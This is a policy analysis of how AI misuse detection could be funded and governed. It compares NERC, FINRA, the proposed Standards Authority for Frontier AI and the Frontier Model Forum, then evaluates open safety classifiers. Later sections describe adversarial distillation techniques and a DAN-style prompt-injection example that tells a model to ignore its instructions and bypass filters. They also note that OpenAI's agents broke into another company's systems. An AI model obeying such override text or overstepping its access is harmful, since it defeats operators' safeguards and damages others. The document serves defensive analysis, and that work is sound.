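NERC pays for the E-ISAC out of its general assessment, so no utility receives a separate bill for threat intelligence. The total is about $114 million for 2026, working backwards from the $153 million that utilities expect to pay in 2029 after three annual rises of 10.3%. A utility that supplied 0.1% of the electricity, enough for roughly 400,000 homes, would owe about $114,000. If a third of that went to the E-ISAC, which is roughly the centre's share of NERC's spending in the early 2020s, the utility would be paying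 $38,000 a year for it, or about ten cents per home. (This ignores adjustments between regions and countries, and the utility pays for its regional body as well.)

The levy doesn't require utilities to share information, so a separate NERC security standard requires them to report certain attacks on critical computer systems to the E-ISAC. Because a utility might still hide a weakness from an organisation that can penalise it, NERC bars E-ISAC staff from passing what they learn to its enforcement staff. An AI body that both collected threat reports and enforced standards would need a similar barrier.

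### Paying without being able to leave

Utilities can object to NERC's budget, but they cannot refuse to pay for it. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups objected that assessments would nearly double in seven years, from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million in 2029. They wanted NERC to keep the annual increases slightly below 10% by rebuilding its reserves more slowly. That would reduce the 2029 assessments by only about $2 million, which suggests they accepted most of the spending.

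They also asked NERC to look for duplicated work, and named threat intelligence and AI security as areas where federal agencies were making similar investments. That is a fair request, since NERC's customers cannot leave. But the MS-ISAC's members had relied on a federal agency and lost the service when the agency's priorities changed. Some duplication may be worth paying for if one of the two funders could withdraw.

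Finally, they asked NERC to explain how growth in electricity use, particularly by computers, would affect each utility's share. If the total stays the same, a utility that connects several large data centres pays more and the others pay less. Similarly, if a levy on AI developers rose with revenue, one company's rapid growth would reduce the others' payments, although that growth might also bring more misuse to detect.

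### What brokers pay FINRA

US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, which has about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered staff. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and disciplines them, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It spends no taxpayer money. Its operating revenue was $1,663 million in 2025 (*2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026), and it forecasts $1,623 million for 2026 (*2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026).

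Part of that money pays for something close to a shared misuse detector. Someone who manipulates share prices can split the trades among several brokers and exchanges so that each sees only a fragment that looks harmless, much as the hacker in the Mexican case divided the work between Claude and ChatGPT. FINRA processes an average of 885 billion market events a day and looks for patterns across 35 exchanges. In 2025 it referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or the police. It can do this because the law requires firms and exchanges to supply the data as well as the money.

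Three fees provide most of FINRA's income. Each reflects something that makes a firm more expensive to regulate, according to the Federal Register notice of FINRA's proposal to raise them (2024). The Gross Income Assessment rises with revenue, the Trading Activity Fee with the amount of trading and the Personnel Assessment with the number of registered staff.

The revenue charge works in bands, like income tax. A firm with up to $1 million in revenue pays a flat $1,200, and a larger firm pays a percentage of the revenue in each higher band. The rates in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* give these charges for 2026:

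| Firm's annual revenue | Revenue charge | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1,200 | 0.24% |
| $10 million | $17,643 | 0.18% |
| $50 million | $142,773 | 0.29% |
| $1 billion | $675,823 | 0.07% |
| $10 billion | $5,856,823 | 0.06% |

The highest rate, 0.39%, applies to revenue between $25 million and $50 million and weighs most on medium-sized firms. The rate on revenue between $100 million and $5 billion is about a seventh of that. A firm with $1 billion in revenue therefore pays less than five times as much as a firm with $50 million, despite having 20 times as much revenue. The rate rises again for the largest firms, to 0.13% on revenue above $25 billion. An AI levy that copied these bands would most burden companies just big enough to start competing with the leaders.

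FINRA's trading fee in 2026 is $0.000195 per share, up to $9.79 per trade, so selling 10,000 shares costs $1.95. Its staff fee is $245 a year for each of the first five people, falling to $225 for the twenty-sixth and beyond. A five-person firm with less than $1 million in revenue would pay $2,425 in revenue and staff fees, before charges for trading, branch offices and exams.

Small firms matter little to FINRA's finances. After a strong 2025, its board approved $150 million in rebates. According to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026), the larger rebate returned the full $1,200 minimum fee and divided the rest in proportion to the other fees each firm had paid. Returning the minimum to all 3,200 firms would cost $3.84 million, less than 4% of that rebate.

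FINRA's board, which includes representatives of the firms and the public, must approve any change in fees. FINRA must then file the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The current increases went through this process in 2024 and take effect in stages until 2029, while the $1,200 minimum stays the same. FINRA also restricts its use of fines to specific purposes, such as investor education, which its board must approve. If fines paid for operating costs, FINRA would have a financial reason to find more violations.

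### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). One attraction of common standards is that no company would have to slow down alone, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026).

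Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

A Chinese business site, Wallstreetcn, gave a detailed account of that report in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks for SAFA:

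- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out promises they have already made voluntarily
- accrediting independent auditors

Detecting misuse is not among them. Incident reports come closest, but a report written after an attack would not replace a feed that warns other developers while the attacker is still active. The working group was also debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some of this testing, lacked the resources to keep up.

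The companies first wanted a body with federal backing. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but 李 reports that the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft order had not won enough support inside the administration.

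The September reports gave no budget or fee scale for SAFA. Its enforcement powers were still undefined, and the companies had not decided who could join. Possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

### A FINRA without a law

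SAFA would differ most from FINRA in its power to collect money. By law, a broker that stops paying FINRA loses the right to do business with the public. Without a similar law, a developer that stopped paying SAFA would lose only its membership, as X did when it left GIFCT, so the payments would be voluntary dues rather than a compulsory levy.

If insurers or government buyers accepted only audits by SAFA's accredited auditors, developers would have a commercial reason to take part, and SAFA could charge the auditors for accreditation. But SAFA's income would then depend on audits, and a detection service that earned nothing from them might have to compete for the money left over.

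No federal law imposes a levy on AI developers to fund safety work. Congress could pass one modeled on the electricity and brokerage laws, under which a private body proposes the charge and a public agency approves it. Courts look at whether the agency supervises the private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits what a private body can do without government supervision. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the charge on telephone companies that pays for service in poor and rural areas because a federal agency makes the final decision, even though a private company helps calculate the charge.

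A compulsory version of SAFA would therefore need the federal oversight that its founders failed to get. Oversight would also help with antitrust law, since three competitors setting charges and standards for the rest of their industry are likely to be investigated.

### What would a levy cost a small developer?

The charge itself need not be large, which weakens the usual objection that established companies can absorb a levy that start-ups cannot. Suppose Congress wanted to give a misuse detection centre the $27 million a year that the MS-ISAC once had, and the developers it covered had combined revenue of $100 billion a year (an invented figure). A flat rate of 0.027% would raise the money, and a start-up with $2 million in revenue would owe $540. Exempting companies that small would hardly change the rate for the others.

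Compliance could cost far more than the levy. In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms and more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations, each of which takes up staff time at the firm. A law could avoid most of this by requiring small developers only to pay the levy. They would get access to the shared detector without meeting the testing and audit rules written for the largest models. Congress could also use some of the levy to help them connect to the detector.

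### Who would control it?

A levy gives the body's operator a steady income from firms that may disagree with it. SAFA would develop the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and some people in the industry fear that this will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models, who might have little say in the rules. 李 recounts that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought that founding such bodies would not necessarily solve AI's governance problems, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to outside worries about risk. Stan notes that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI the same month.

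FINRA's defenders can point to the public members of its board, the SEC's control over its fees, and audits of the SEC's supervision by Congress's watchdog. None of these protections depends on the good will of the largest brokers. NERC's payers can also appeal to a public agency, though they seldom get much of a reduction. The three companies planning SAFA could copy FINRA's mixed board on their own, but only a government can put a regulator above it. Beyond the risk of high prices, a misuse-detection body controlled by its largest payers might look hardest for the misuse that embarrasses them, or treat a model that anyone can download as a threat because it competes with theirs.

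### Foreign and open-weight developers

A levy can be collected only from companies within the law's jurisdiction. Utilities cannot move their power lines abroad, and NERC's agreements with Canadian authorities cover most of the grid that the United States shares with its neighbours. AI developers, however, can operate from anywhere. Even in the United States, a charge on revenue would collect little from a company that gives its model away, although criminals may use that model heavily. 李 reports that SAFA did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in its first round of evaluations, but might include them later if their models became capable enough.

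A levy could be charged to the companies that run models for customers, wherever the models came from. A cloud provider that hosts a Chinese open-weight model for American businesses has revenue in the United States and, unlike the model's maker, can see the traffic. It could both pay the levy and run the detector. FINRA's trading fee is a precedent because it is charged on the activity that needs monitoring. The AI equivalent might be a tiny charge per million words processed, which would have to be low enough that customers did not move to a host abroad.

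A levy would still not reach people who run a model on their own computers, where no provider can see them. This would not undermine the funding, because the companies that the levy does reach would still be paying for a detector that protects their own services. Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because they could pay nothing and still use whatever the levied firms release to everyone. The body could share sensitive intelligence only with those who pay, but if it published a classifier, American developers would be paying for their rivals' safety too. They may not mind much, since both have an interest in preventing disasters.

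## The Frontier Model Forum: a private exchange paid for by six companies

No law requires AI developers to fund misuse detection, but six of them pay for a private exchange. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes advice on safety practices, supports research and runs a confidential channel through which members warn each other about attacks on their models. Its fees are tiny compared with the members' revenue, so how much members are willing to share and the rules that exclude most other developers limit the exchange more than money does.

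### About $500,000 a year each

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, although it says it does not lobby. Members' fees fund it. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

The 2025 figure averages $500,000 for each of the six members. The Forum does not publish what each company pays, but its tax filing for the year to June 2024, which Siviq republished, suggests an equal split. The filing lists exactly $2,000,000 in membership dues, or $500,000 for each of the four founders, and Amazon and Meta joined only six weeks before that year ended. The Forum was still owed $500,000 at year-end, which could be one company's fee.

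| Organisation | Annual income | Members | Income per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, fiscal 2025 | $3.0m | 6 | $500,000 |
| Cyber Threat Alliance, 2024 | $3.1m | 32 | $96,000 |
| GIFCT, 2025 | $3.8m | 39 | $96,000 |

The Forum's income per member is about five times that of the other two exchanges, but its members are far richer than most of theirs. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so it takes in $500,000 about every four minutes. At that price, no member saves much by letting the others pay, and even a tenfold increase in fees would cost each company very little. The Forum's budget is small for what it might do. The MS-ISAC, which paid analysts to watch for attacks around the clock, had a budget nine times as large in its last year of federal funding.

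The Forum spent $1.03 million in the year to June 2024, including $202,278 on lawyers, about eight times the $24,634 it spent on information technology. Some of the legal work must have gone into setting up the organisation, whose director started in October 2023 and whose next employee started in March 2024. But legal spending was this high even though the members had not yet signed a sharing agreement.

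Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of the Forum's spending in fiscal 2024 and 2025. The annual report gives no separate cost for the exchange. If the Forum spent all of its 2025 revenue, its programmes cost about $1.8 million that year, including work on biology, cybersecurity and safety frameworks. The members' staff find the attacks, test the jailbreaks and decide what to pass on. As at GIFCT, the cost of their time doesn't appear in the accounts.

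### Six votes and no outsiders

Each voting member appoints one director. The annual report lists six directors, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. OpenAI's director is Sasha Baker, who also spoke for the company about its pilot with the MS-ISAC.

The Forum's board gives each company one seat, which is fairer than GIFCT's arrangement, where three founders hold permanent seats and the other members share two. But large developers hold all six votes, and the board has no equivalent of the IWF's independent trustees, who can object when a decision suits the funders and harms the public.

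### What members may share

All six companies are party to the voluntary agreement of March 2025, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee. (Chris Meserole is the Forum's executive director.) The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data.
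- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share attackers' identities, methods and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or operating without human control.

The playbook that got past Claude's safeguards in the Mexican case would count as a vulnerability. The theft of access keys by GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies, would count as a threat. A scam network that writes its messages from an ordinary paid account fits less well, because it may not have broken into anything or defeated any safeguard. The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow so that teams working on the gravest risks can share information without sorting through reports of little value. As a result, much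 of what OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their public threat reports, such as fraud and covert propaganda, probably falls outside the agreement.

Before signing the agreement, members started cautiously with briefings on already public work, including OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks Anthropic had published, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum also helped notify researchers at the other companies.

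A company that receives information may use it only for listed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine, including detecting attackers, testing models, strengthening safeguards and planning for emergencies. Members may also use the information to generate training examples that fix a known safety gap.

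These limits protect the sender's commercial secrets. If a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model is dangerously good at biology, it also tells them how good the model is. A rival is allowed to use the warning to improve its own safety tests but not to plan a competing product. This rule would be hard to enforce, because staff who read the warning cannot forget it and the published terms include no audit or penalty. Compliance therefore depends mainly on trust and on each member's wish to keep receiving information. Olson thought small groups could manage this better than large ones, since everyone notices when a member stops contributing.

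### Antitrust law

Competitors could use such a channel to coordinate prices or shut out a rival, so the Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers on what the companies could safely share. It says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but describes them only in general terms.

Official antitrust guidance has gaps. In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. A joint opinion from 2014 says cooperation on cybersecurity is unlikely to break antitrust law. But it does not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese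 Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months. That is too slow to help during an attack. Lawfare argues that the uncertainty discourages developers from cooperating on safety, and suggests that Congress create a legal safe harbour or that the agencies restore their guidance. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and wanted companies to know when the public might see information they volunteer to the government.

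The six companies have large legal departments and can handle this uncertainty, though it costs them money. A small developer would find it harder to pay lawyers to approve each exchange, so a clear exemption might help small companies more than it would help the Forum's current members.

### What members have exchanged

Members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it would share with the Forum its approach to a classifier for nuclear questions.

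The Forum has used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing whether they follow it. If all six companies refuse the same requests, an attacker gains less by taking a refused question to another chatbot. But if their shared standard is too strict, all six will refuse legitimate researchers too. Evelyn Douek raised a similar objection to GIFCT, where one company's mistake could spread to the others.

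The Forum says the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it publishes no figures to support this. Lantern, the child-safety exchange, reports how many signals its participants share and how many accounts they act against, and GIFCT reports how many hashes it holds and what kinds of content they represent. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the Forum's members exchange, how fast the warnings arrive or whether one company supplies most of them. A yearly count would not help attackers, and GIFCT publishes one on a similar budget.

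Without such figures, it is hard to say whether $3 million is enough. If members share little through the exchange, it might need more staff to encourage them, or they might already deal with each other directly and have little use for a central body.

### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and voluntary, runs in several directions, and is meant to prevent harm. An incident report usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event serious enough to trigger a legal duty. The Forum treats incident response, which means containing the damage, as a separate job because an agency that receives a report may have nobody able to act on it.

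The Forum fears that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report. If a law required developers to report any jailbreak they knew of that could extract instructions for a weapon, a company that warned five competitors about a flaw in its own model would create a record that regulators might use against it. Each competitor would also have to work out whether it had to file a report. The company's lawyers might advise saying nothing until the flaw was fixed, when a warning would be less useful to the others.

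The Forum also worries about deadlines that come before a company has found the cause of an incident, and about definitions so broad that serious reports get lost among minor ones. It would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels.

These are reasonable concerns, but they come from a body whose members would have to file the reports. The electricity industry combines voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting by keeping what the E-ISAC learns away from enforcement staff. A similar barrier for AI would address the fear of punishment without exempting developers from reporting. Voluntary sharing among six companies also leaves the public uninformed when the companies want to keep a failure quiet, which is a large part of the case for mandatory reports.

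### Sharing evidence of model copying

In 2026 members began using the exchange to address adversarial distillation, which costs them money directly. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Forum calls it adversarial when an outsider does it without permission.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how copiers train their own models on a stronger model's output. They may send the stronger model many difficult problems and ask it to write out its reasoning. Because developers usually hide a model's full reasoning, copiers also ask the stronger model to correct their own model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the marks. A teacher or researcher might send any of these requests for innocent reasons.

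On 23 February 2026, the day the Forum published that brief, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The pattern is visible only when the accounts are linked, and developers could link more of them by sharing information. Anthropic called for coordinated action across the industry.

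Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying.

There is a safety argument for this, because a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that if the copier then releases the model openly, criminals can use it without worrying that anyone will stop them. He thought efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against copying.

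The companies also have a commercial motive to prevent copying. Many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones, according to FDD's brief, so a developer may protect its own sales each time it prevents a copy. Preventing copying is therefore like the earlier example in which a large firm gained enough from a detector to pay for it alone. Preventing scams, by contrast, wins a developer few sales.

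This suggests that firms will contribute most readily when detection protects their own business. The evidence is thin, because outsiders cannot compare members' efforts to detect copying with their efforts to detect biological misuse. But if the pattern holds, the commercial motive could help pay for detecting other kinds of misuse. Software and staff that link fraudulent accounts across companies would also help catch criminals such as GTG-50020. Protection against copying would then be the private benefit that Olson thought large groups needed to offer their members.

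Members whose fees buy protection from competitors may also want the Forum's staff to spend more time on copying and less on misuse that hurts outsiders. Because companies accused of copying are competitors too, a joint decision to cut off their accounts would look more like an antitrust problem than a joint decision to ban a hacker would. FDD's brief warns that companies may have to share large amounts of user data, or information they use to set prices. Several providers could also ban a start-up at once because it sent a model thousands of test questions for a legitimate product.

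The exchange has not ended the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), seven months after Anthropic named the same company. Just Security describes the response to such campaigns as uncoordinated and blames fear of antitrust law. Members may therefore be sharing less than the April report implied.

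### Who cannot join

An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. *Frontier Model Forum*, Google's 2023 founding announcement, limited the term to models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. The Forum now uses a wider definition, which includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by common benchmarks or by tests of dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore be several months behind the leaders and still qualify, but one that builds only small, specialised models cannot.

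Applicants also need a record of work on safety. According to the Forum's membership page in 2024, they had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside evaluations, and have safety reviews that could delay a release. They also had to take part in the Forum's activities and support it financially for at least three years.

At $500,000 a year, that commitment would come to $1.5 million. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend a quarter of its revenue on the annual fee, whereas the flat-rate levy in the earlier example would cost it $540. Scaling the fee to revenue would solve that problem, but the start-up still couldn't join because it would fail the capability test. GIFCT has no minimum size and pays staff to help applicants qualify.

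No start-up or smaller company belongs to the Forum, according to Just Security, and neither does SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. The membership leaves out many of the companies least able to detect attackers on their own, as well as the attackers' likely victims. Meserole told Congress that AI-assisted hacking would hit small operators in water, energy, health care and local government especially hard. These operators learn what the Forum's members know only when a member publishes it or passes it on through another channel.

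Chinese developers are absent as well. The capability test probably would not exclude the best of them, but the safety criteria might, and an applicant would have to persuade a body whose members accuse several Chinese companies of theft. Keeping them out protects intelligence about Chinese attackers and model copiers. But a warning about a new way to extract weapons instructions would be worth sending to Chinese developers too, because the weapon would be just as dangerous if their models helped someone build it.

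The Forum admits developers of open-weight models, including Meta, which joined after releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. These developers can test a model against shared jailbreaks before releasing it. After release, warnings about attackers are more useful to the companies that host the model for customers than to its developer.

Some companies outside the Forum have formed their own group. In July 2026 Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 30 companies, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that those three companies did not join. The alliance plans to build open defensive tools, and its members include IBM, Dell and Microsoft, according to Sweezy (2026), in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*. Microsoft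 belongs to both groups, so it could tell each what the other needs, though the Forum's agreement limits what it can share.

### The plan to let others in

The Forum hoped to widen access in several ways, including the pilot with other frontier developers that it planned in February 2026. It also wanted to distribute tools too sensitive to publish. In May it added that it was exploring exchanges with governments.

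The Forum does not appear to have announced a pilot since then. Its *Publications*, which covers both news and reports, includes nothing about one up to September 2026. The Forum may have started one without announcing it, since it says little about the exchange in general.

Meserole asked Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster. He is probably right about the speed, but the Forum runs one of those channels, and small developers would remain outside that channel if the government followed his advice without attaching conditions. The planned AI-ISAC could be open to many more companies.

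An agreement with the White House might bring other large developers closer. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted voluntary safety commitments, with deadlines agreed in December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of the year, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

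Four of the six signatories belong to the Forum, all but SpaceX and Nvidia. Those two would be natural candidates for the pilot because they have already accepted common commitments with Forum members. Amazon and Microsoft pay for the Forum but did not sign. The five commitments concern each company's own controls and do not require any company to share information or money. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would add another membership list. A small developer would need policy staff just to keep up with all these groups.

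### The AI Safety Fund

In late 2023, the four founding companies and several donors also set up a separate pool of money for research, the $12 million AI Safety Fund. The donors included Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk. The Forum has not said how much came from companies and how much from philanthropy. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not among the listed supporters.

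The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round in November 2025. The average grant rose from about $330,000 to about $470,000. Some of the grants paid for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio, a non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, often based on a photograph of an experiment. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

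These tests measure what a model can do, so they do not detect attackers directly. But they help a developer decide which subjects its classifiers should guard most closely, and the developer can use a set of dangerous prompts to check whether a classifier catches them. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain the virology questions without joining the Forum. A review of whether releasing the bacterial prompts would be dangerous was still pending.

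A one-off fund suits building tests better than annual dues would, because a test costs a lot to build and little to share, and donors can pay for it without promising indefinite support. But a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models improve, and somebody then has to pay for a new set.

The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. This kept the grants going, as the Center for Internet Security kept the MS-ISAC running when federal money ran out, but it weakened the fund's independence. Researchers who want money to evaluate frontier models now apply to an organisation whose board consists of the companies that make those models. The Forum could reduce this conflict of interest by letting outside scientists choose the grantees.

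Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million for research, so less than $2 million of the fund is probably left. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent gaps. Its annual report mentions no plan to refill the fund, although another $12 million, split evenly, would cost each of the six members $2 million, or about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

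## Safety classifiers released for anyone to run

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange serves six companies, but several large developers also publish safety classifiers that anyone can download. The best known are OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard. The developer pays for training once, and whoever runs a copy pays for the computing and for the people who check what it flags.

### One decision, from policy to label

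OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Its licence lets anyone use and modify the models for free. The method comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded the model when its judgement matched that of human experts.

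The classifier takes a written policy and a piece of content. Groq, a company that hosts the smaller model, gives an example policy in its documentation, *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The policy covers prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the instructions an AI system's operator has set. It defines its terms and lists violations, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions or hiding commands in encoded text. It then lists what users may do, such as ask about the system's limitations, and ends with four labelled examples.

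The message in Groq's example tells the model to ignore its instructions, become an unrestricted character called DAN and explain how to bypass content filters. The classifier writes out its reasoning about the policy, then returns the number 1 for a violation, the category "Direct Override" and a one-sentence explanation. The operator's software then blocks the message, sends it to a reviewer or just records it.

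If the operator runs a role-playing game and wants to allow invented characters, it can edit the policy, and the change applies to the next message. Reviewers can read the classifier's reasoning to see why it flagged something, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain errors, including descriptions of a policy the operator never supplied.

### Classifiers with fixed categories

Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023. Later versions use 14 categories of harm from MLCommons, an industry consortium, ranging from violent crimes to abuse of tools that execute code. According to Mozilla's documentation, *Llama Guard*, the model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates. Meta released Llama Guard 4, which also handles images, in April 2025. It does not appear to have released a newer version, although Alibaba and Nvidia have since published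 competing classifiers.

Developers train such a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. It has to infer the rules from these examples because it never receives the policy, so changing a rule means collecting new examples and retraining it. However, it is usually faster and cheaper to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

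Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is slightly more flexible because it has a third label, "controversial", which a strict service can treat as unsafe and a permissive one as safe. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a second version checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so the operator can stop the answer partway through.

### What outside tests found

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared 35 open classifiers on 19 groups of tests. They built one of the classifiers themselves and assembled the Russian tests, which partly overlap with its training data, so its own scores deserve less weight than the differences between the others. These are the results for four of them:

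| Classifier | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Missed when disguised | Flagged when disguised | Injections caught, English | Injections caught, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 2% | 13% | 13% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 8% | 3% | 15% | 5% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 43% | 2% | 38% | 8% | 71% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 38% | 7% | 16% | 24% | 66% | 53% |

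The first four columns are for requests in Russian. Some requests were disguised, for example by swapping letters for symbols, spelling Russian in Latin letters or typing with the keyboard set to the wrong alphabet. Llama Guard 4 caught more of the disguised harmful requests than of the plain ones, but it also flagged 24% of the disguised harmless ones, so it may have been reacting partly to the odd spelling.

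The comparison is a little unfair to Meta. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists seven languages that Meta added to Llama Guard, and Russian is not among them. Meta also makes a separate small model for detecting prompt injection, which *AprielGuard* (2025) describes. But Llama Guard 4 trailed in English too. On Aegis 2.0, an English set of prompts from Nvidia that covers many types of harm, it scored 0.71, against 0.86 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. (The score, called F1, falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text, and a perfect classifier scores 1.)

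The injection tests use the same 4,417 attacks in English and Russian, so they isolate the effect of translation. Qwen3Guard caught more attacks in Russian, while Llama Guard 4 caught fewer. A small developer therefore can't infer from an English score how well a classifier works in its customers' language. Pakzad (2026) argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that classifiers should be tested by language and context as closely as the models they protect.

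Accuracy also varies with the type of content. Twelve of the 15 classifiers that Oblakov and colleagues compared in detail scored above 0.8 on the Aegis prompts, but none scored above 0.61 on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot. OpenAI reports about 0.8 on ToxicChat for gpt-oss-safeguard, using a short policy that its staff wrote for the test. The experiments differ in other ways, but a definition of harm that fits the test probably helped. The model's score therefore also depends on who writes the policy, as *AprielGuard* found when it had to supply its own.

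### The gap to closed models

A harder test is whether a classifier can follow a long policy it has never encountered. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations about subjects such as fraud, privacy and critical infrastructure. The classifier had to list exactly the rules that each conversation broke. Some policies contained only independent rules. Others added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules in made-up concepts that no model could have learned in training.

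| Conversations labelled with no mistakes | Independent rules | With exceptions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
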